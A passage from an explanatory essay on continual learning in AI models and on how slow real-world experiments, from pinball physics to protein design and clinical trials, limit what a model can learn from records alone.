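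A slot-machine experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence that a model can learn by imitation how to learn from new experience. The transformer learned to imitate the exploration rule UCB in games where the rewards were nearly always on the odd-numbered machines. In the test, the rewards were nearly always on the even-numbered machines, and the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB itself. It had evidently learned to explore instead of learning which machines were good. The small Qwen models provide similar evidence, because they learned UCB from much shorter games than they later played.

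But UCB stores only an average and a count for each option, or 20 numbers for ten machines, and a network can recompute these from its context. The Breakout program stores what it has learned in an entire network's weights. Imitation can therefore teach a network to learn in at least some cases, but so far the convincing cases are those that require storing very little.

Byrnes suggested a test to distinguish learning a solution from learning how to learn. Researchers could cut off the training histories while the original learner was still improving, then see whether a model trained to imitate it improved beyond the best performance in those histories. He suspects that nobody has reported this because it doesn't work. A commenter offered a later system as a counterexample, but eventually agreed that its published graph didn't show the imitator outperforming the original learner. Byrnes dismisses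 the whole line of research based on three papers, which may be too sweeping, but his test is fair and a positive result would be strong evidence against his view.

### Changing the weights after all

If activations aren't enough, developers could let the weights change during use. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network already knew. A shop model trained for a month on umbrella borrowers might get worse at ordering stock. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers limit the damage by mixing old data with the new, or by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on.

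A common add-on is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a large table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + αBA

where α sets the size of the change. If W has 2,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 2,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they contain only 80,000.

The Japanese company Sakana AI trained a network to write these add-ons (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026, *Doc-to-LoRA*). The method builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in view. Distillation normally takes many rounds of training for each document. Sakana's network learned from a large number of documents to produce the finished add-on in one go.

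On a reading test called SQuAD, the model with the add-on reached 82.5% of the score it got when it could see the passage. Producing the add-on took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. In a simpler test, the system learned from texts of at most 256 tokens but could still absorb a number hidden in a text of about 40,000 tokens, five times as much as the underlying model could read at once.

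A network acquired this learning process partly by imitation, and the process does change weights. Still, Byrnes doesn't count it as continual learning in his sense. The add-on can be only about as good as its teacher, which is the same model with the document in its context. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context, the add-on will mostly reproduce that failure.

Moving what a model has read into its weights might still help it learn concepts that build on one another. If the first chapter of a textbook explains matrices, the model could understand that chapter, move it into the weights, and then read the second chapter with the concept of matrices already available to its early layers. Charakorn and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about a document it had absorbed, which doesn't show that absorbing one document helps the model understand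 the next.

*Teaching AI to learn* describes two attempts by Google to build the updates into the network. In Titans, a small memory module changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a system that learned like a person would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve, and people still do both for the models.

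Developers can also train networks directly for continual learning. In *Automating Continual Learning*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained self-modifying networks to do well on old tasks as well as new ones, and the networks learned their own ways to avoid forgetting. This is closer to the family of adjustable learning algorithms that Byrnes accepted in principle, since engineers built in the ability to change and the networks learned through training how to use it.

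The available methods have different weaknesses when tasks arrive one after another and facts go out of date. Improving a model's written instructions helps it adapt quickly to the latest task but tends to make it worse at later ones. Distillation builds up knowledge steadily but is poor at replacing outdated facts, such as a rival's old prices. Reinforcement learning during use handles changed facts best but works less well when rewards are noisy, and a shop's weekly profit is very noisy.

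### Waiting for the next model

A less ambitious plan is to rely on notes in the short run and on new models in the long run. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model that can hold a million tokens and needs half of them for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes from each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then its developers may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. Longer documents stay on disk until the model needs them. Developers can also train models to write better notes by scoring how well a fresh copy performs with them.

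The plan separates having the right information from becoming more intelligent, which happens only with the next generation of models. A reader added that notes published online can end up in the next model's training data, and their lessons then reach its weights. If developers shortened the gap between models from months to a day, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning.

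Byrnes agrees that a system that regularly retrained on its own output would be a real continual learner. He would credit the retraining code for the learning, not imitation, and he doesn't expect language models in a closed loop to invent useful concepts and get them into their own weights. One critic who had long shared his doubts about context now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough. Byrnes declined to argue the point when asked why such a loop would fail, and said time would tell.

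This plan is also close to what Javed wants, because the learning doesn't stop. How often the model is retrained matters a great deal for the shop. If the model can absorb the idea of borrowers within a week, it can build on that idea this season, instead of relying on its notes all through a wet winter because retraining is six months away.

### How many new concepts does hard work need?

Some of Byrnes's critics think the limitation may not matter much in practice. A model might automate most AI research, for example, by combining well-developed ideas from statistics, computer science and engineering. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks the training data cover so much that a model can do a great deal with the concepts it already has. An eight-hour programming task would involve learning for most programmers, but he wouldn't describe it as learning for a model trained on billions of lines of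 code. But he expects models to struggle with large private systems full of interlocking details that appear nowhere on the internet.

Mathematics looks like a good place to test this, because some of its problems can be solved with known ideas and others need new ones. In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. He said this before the AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that September, so he was not judging that result.

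The importance of a result also doesn't show whether it contains a new concept. When Gowers and Hales credit an AI with the unit distance counterexample, they are judging who found the argument. A brilliant counterexample can come from combining existing constructions in a way nobody had tried, and mathematicians may use a definition from a modest paper for a century. Better evidence of a new concept would be other mathematicians adopting a definition from an AI's proof and using it on different problems, though it usually takes years to see whether this has happened.

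These results show that a system can solve problems that experts couldn't solve for decades, whether or not it needed new concepts. That makes Byrnes's limit less important for a shop, where a manager rarely needs an idea as far from familiar ones as the matrix was in the 1800s. The limit could still matter over a long career, if each year's best ideas depend on the ideas of the year before.

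## How far do slow real-world experiments limit a model that has had none?

The manager in the discount example could have found out by experiment whether discounts help, but it would have taken her about 15 years. Discounts raised the chance of a good week from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, at the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, she would need about

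n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

weeks with a discount and as many without. (The 7.84 comes from the 80% and the 5%.) Cleverness can't make the weeks pass faster, but knowledge can reduce how many she needs. If she knows to compare high-season weeks only with each other, and low-season weeks likewise, the total falls from about 770 weeks to about 490. A chain with fifty branches could run the trial in all of them at once and finish within about three months.

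So the sceptical argument's third premise, that real-world experiments are slow, is true of this experiment. How slow an experiment is depends partly on what the experimenter already knows, and some people think enough knowledge could make experiments unnecessary.

### Does experience teach anything except how the world works?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, starts from what a rule of thumb is. It records that in an environment E, an action a tends to lead to a goal G. The best action is the one that makes the goal most likely:

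a* = argmax P(G | E, a)

The formula does not include a list of past attempts. Trying things out can teach people how E works, but Ruthenis argues that further attempts give them no new information once they know that. Someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses and heard the rules again would see immediately that the centre is a good first move. Mathematicians also don't learn to use a new theorem by writing random strings of symbols and checking which ones are valid.

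Ruthenis thinks people overrate practice for two reasons. Practice is usually the easiest way to find out how something works, and it trains intuitions that are much faster than deliberate reasoning, which is why nobody plans each muscle movement in a fight. Ruthenis expects a superintelligent system to succeed at the first attempt even in fields that are new to it, such as nanotechnology, because it would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning.

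The conclusion follows if the system knows how the environment works and can afford the computation. Critics deny both.

A computer can check all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses almost instantly, but none can do the same for chess. AlphaZero had the exact rules and still needed tens of millions of games against itself as a practical way to work out their consequences. Ruthenis could accept this, since games inside a computer are closer to thinking than to real-world experience. Physics is harder to simulate. One critic pointed out that the computation needed to simulate electrons grows exponentially with their number, so it is often cheaper to build a tiny structure and test it. A full description of 50 interacting particles with two states each can take 2⁵⁰ numbers, about a million billion, and every extra particle doubles that.

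Scientists usually avoid such calculations by using simpler models. For example, they predict the orbits of planets with Newton's laws and ignore the atoms. Another critic replied that most of the experiments are for finding a simple model that works, and that rocket engines, stock markets and politics have no equivalent of Newton's laws.

A critic also objected that people say experience is needed precisely to learn how the environment works, and noted that the essay gave no example of a major physical technology that anyone had built without trying things out. Ruthenis answered that engineers could in principle build a working rocket on the first try, without prototypes. They could learn the relevant physics from small experiments, some of which needn't involve rockets, but this would cost far more than building prototypes.

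The uranium bomb of 1945 had no full-scale test before its use because its designers trusted their calculations and laboratory measurements, but those measurements took years of work. Ruthenis's answer shows that a trial of the finished product is sometimes unnecessary, not that a system could manage with no experiments.

### Predicting a pinball

Heninger, the critic who pointed out how much computation it takes to simulate electrons, also used the example of pinball. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a hypothetical frictionless table with three round bumpers. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm.

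Suppose the ball's path is a tiny distance db to one side of where we think it is. Because the bumper is curved, the ball hits it at a slightly different angle. If θ is the expected angle, the difference is

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

The bounce doubles this, so the real and expected paths now differ in direction by 2dθ. By the time the ball reaches the next bumper, they are at least 2L dθ apart. As cos θ is never more than 1, the new error is at least

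(2L/R) × db = 5db

and after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ times the original. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Better instruments don't help much. If we know the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction fails by the fourth bounce, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately only gets us to the eighth.

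A real table also has worn rubber and slight bumps that a photograph may not show. The critic concluded that not even a superintelligence could play an unfamiliar table at expert level from a photograph alone. But it wouldn't need the thousands of games a person plays. A model could learn the table's quirks from camera recordings of the ball rolling over every part of the table from a few directions and hitting each bumper at several speeds and angles.

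Ruthenis took this as agreement, because the measurements would make it possible to learn how the table works without practising the game. Both agree that a player needs some information from this particular table and that a small amount may be enough. They disagree about nanotechnology. Ruthenis thinks existing data may already be enough to work out how to design it, because every observation contains some information about the laws of physics, whereas almost none contains information about one pinball table. The critic thinks a clever system could measure a library of small structures and predict many others from them, but would always need some experiments.

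Practice doesn't solve the exponential growth of errors, which is a different problem from the worn rubber. Even someone who has played 10,000 games can't predict the twelfth bounce. Professionals deal with this by avoiding the bumpers. According to Heninger, they catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. A reader replied in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* that controlling something usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that require genius when you could avoid them.

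Every catch also stops the errors from growing, since the player can aim again from a known position. A shop manager can limit her errors in a similar way by ordering umbrellas weekly from a supplier who delivers quickly, instead of guessing in September how wet the winter will be. She pays a little more for each umbrella but only has to predict one week at a time. A model could learn from records alone that long-range weather forecasts are poor, and choose the faster supplier on its first day.

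### Making each real experiment go further

Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, argues that people who expect superintelligence drew the wrong lesson from chess programs, which kept improving long after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. He objects that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data. Chess is an exception because its rules are enough to simulate it perfectly. A simulator of a high street has to be built from records of how shoppers behave, and if nobody has recorded how they respond to an umbrella rental scheme, a faster computer can't supply that data.

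Yang also sees the time and expense of acting as the main obstacle but is more hopeful about simulation. Slow feedback wastes time and can also spoil the training. Suppose a shop agent tries an unusual loyalty scheme and gets the results three months later, after training has updated its policy 50 times. The standard correction weights the result by how much more likely the current policy is to choose the scheme than the old one was. If each update made the choice 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so this one result could outweigh everything else the agent learned that day. Methods like GRPO prevent this by limiting the effect of results whose weights are far from 1, but then the agent may learn nothing from them. This is a serious flaw because decisions with slow results are often the most important ones.

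Yang proposes putting a learned world model between the agent and the real world. The model would predict each action's result and reward, as well as how long it would take and how much money it would cost. It would also generate realistic tasks for the agent to practise on. The agent could use the time and cost predictions to try quick, cheap actions before committing to one that takes weeks. Practising in the model would also be safer than practising in somebody's live account, where a mistake might send their money to a stranger.

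The agent would still act in the real world occasionally, in a larger version of Dyna's cycle. Yang's plan therefore reduces the number of real experiments but still requires some, which is compatible with Lee's objection. Yang and Lee differ mainly in how much they expect can be learned from a given amount of real data.

### First attempts in biology

When a critic doubted that existing data could reveal so much, Ruthenis cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold learned from known structures and largely solved a problem that biologists had been unable to solve for fifty years. Those structures contained far more information than people had extracted from them. AlphaFold also learned a shortcut from these examples instead of simulating the protein's atoms, which partly answers the objection about how much computation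 is needed.

But those examples came from experiments. Laboratories had spent decades working out well over 100,000 protein structures, often by firing X-rays at crystals, and had published them in a common format. A model can learn a lot from other people's experiments when they are plentiful and consistent, as AlphaFold did. Ruthenis acknowledges that it is a matter of informal judgement whether the existing data are as informative about nanotechnology.

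Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also easier to learn from records than designing a new protein to do a job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) tested protein design. According to *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), the researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 then wrote programs to design small proteins that would fit. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose the candidates, and the company Onava made and tested them.

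Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding to their target. The number of such designs per target ranged from 1 to 18.

An 11% success rate is very good for a first attempt, since a random chain of amino acids would almost never bind to a chosen spot. It also means that any single design will probably fail. If each design independently has a 10.9% chance, a laboratory needs 26 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success:

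1 − (1 − 0.109)²⁶ ≈ 0.95

The laboratory can test all 26 in one batch, so a low success rate uses more materials but adds little time. Testing takes much longer when each design depends on the previous result, because the tests must run in sequence.

GPT-6.2 usually did better when it changed something that already worked. In a second experiment, it wrote new sequences for existing small proteins. Of these, 75 of 88 (85%) bound a target called MDM2, and 26 of 42 (62%) bound VEGF-A. It also redesigned the parts of antibodies that attach to a protein called IL-4Rα, and 128 of 182 (70%) bound. PD-1 was the exception, with only 8 of 59 (14%) binding. The two experiments differ in several ways, but we would expect this pattern if first attempts are most reliable close to the records.

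The 10.9% is below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) points out. The gap doesn't show that practice in the laboratory helps, because RFdiffusion also learned from recorded structures. On one computer test of protein design, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But such scores are hard to interpret without laboratory work. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) notes that memorisation may have affected some of the computer tests. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier project, says computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because it is unclear whether higher scores mean more useful proteins.

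Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. The tests didn't establish whether the new proteins also attach to other things, remain stable, have the intended effect on cells or are safe. Drug developers have to answer these questions too, and some take years to answer.

### How quickly the results come back

The time and cost of feedback vary enormously between fields, and sometimes within one.

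| Field | How soon a result arrives | What limits the number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds or minutes, when a program checks the proof | Computing power |
| Software | Seconds for most tests, hours or days for training a model | Computing power |
| Robotics | Seconds or minutes, at the speed of the robot | Robots, repairs and people to reset the scene |
| Medicine | Hours or days for many laboratory tests, years for large clinical trials | Patients, safety and the time diseases take |
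| Politics | Days for a poll, years for an election or a new law | Nobody can rerun the event, and opponents adapt |

Practice by trial and error has worked best in the first two rows, as we would expect from Yang's argument. Mathematics is close to the case Ruthenis describes, because we know all the axioms and rules of proof, and the only difficulty is working out what follows from them.

Automation can move some work up the table by making experiments faster. Scientific American describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks in which an AI-driven laboratory spent two months testing more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein, or about 600 a day. At that rate, an experimenter doesn't need to be right the first time. The project cut the cost of production by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark from a university laboratory.

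No laboratory can speed up a clinical trial in the same way, because testing whether patients stay well for five years means following them for five years. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from target discovery to US approval. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials gets approved. A model that tripled this rate would be very valuable, but about 70% of its drugs would still fail in trials despite careful design and animal testing.

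Politics may be the hardest field in which to learn by experiment. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections, under changing rules and with different voters. Campaigns can test advertisements on small groups, but they can't rerun an election with another candidate. Few politicians fight more than a dozen elections, so they must learn most of their strategy from history, colleagues and smaller contests. If people can become good strategists this way, strategy doesn't always require running many experiments oneself. But politicians also have decades of experience with people, which a model trained only on records lacks.

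### Becoming a strategist and succeeding at a task

An experienced shop manager who moves to a new town will probably need to try a few prices before she finds the right one. She lacks a fact about the town, but she is still a strategist, and working out how to learn that fact efficiently is part of her skill.

Needing experiments to succeed at a particular task is therefore different from needing them to become a strategist at all. The evidence that capable strategists often need them for particular tasks is very strong. It includes the worn pinball table, the 287 protein designs that showed no sign of binding, and the drugs that fail in trials. Silver and Sutton's point that new discoveries have to be tested against reality also supports this claim.

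None of this evidence shows that a model needs to run experiments during its training. GPT-6.2's failures would support that claim if a copy with laboratory practice did much better on new targets, given the same information about them. Even then, the practised copy might do better only because it had learned more facts about proteins. The evidence would be stronger if the practised copy chose better experiments in a field where neither copy had practised.

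Slow experiments limit a model much more if it must learn strategy from them than if it needs them only to learn local conditions. AlphaStar had 60,000 years of play. If a model needed a similar amount of practice to learn retail strategy, and could practise only in real shops, it would need 60,000 shops for a year, with real customers putting up with its early mistakes. If it were already a competent strategist and lacked only local knowledge, it would need just the tests any newcomer would run, perhaps fewer if it had read more. The sceptical argument concludes that a system must act in the world for a long time before it becomes a strategist, which depends on the model having to learn strategy through real-world practice.

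Deciding how many tests to run, and judging whether a good week was luck, is a strategic skill that experience may teach better than reading, so the two claims overlap here. In TasteVal, human experts were still better than the models at telling real improvements from chance. A model could practise this in software, where results come back quickly, but it isn't clear how well the skill would carry over to a shop, where each result takes a week and the customers change in the meantime.

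For a system that already has the skill, the remaining question is how much faster than people it could work. The critic who used the pinball example said the disagreement was about whether a superintelligence could do 500 years of research in five weeks or in 50 years. On the slower estimate, experiments would hold it back a great deal, but it would still work ten times as fast as people.
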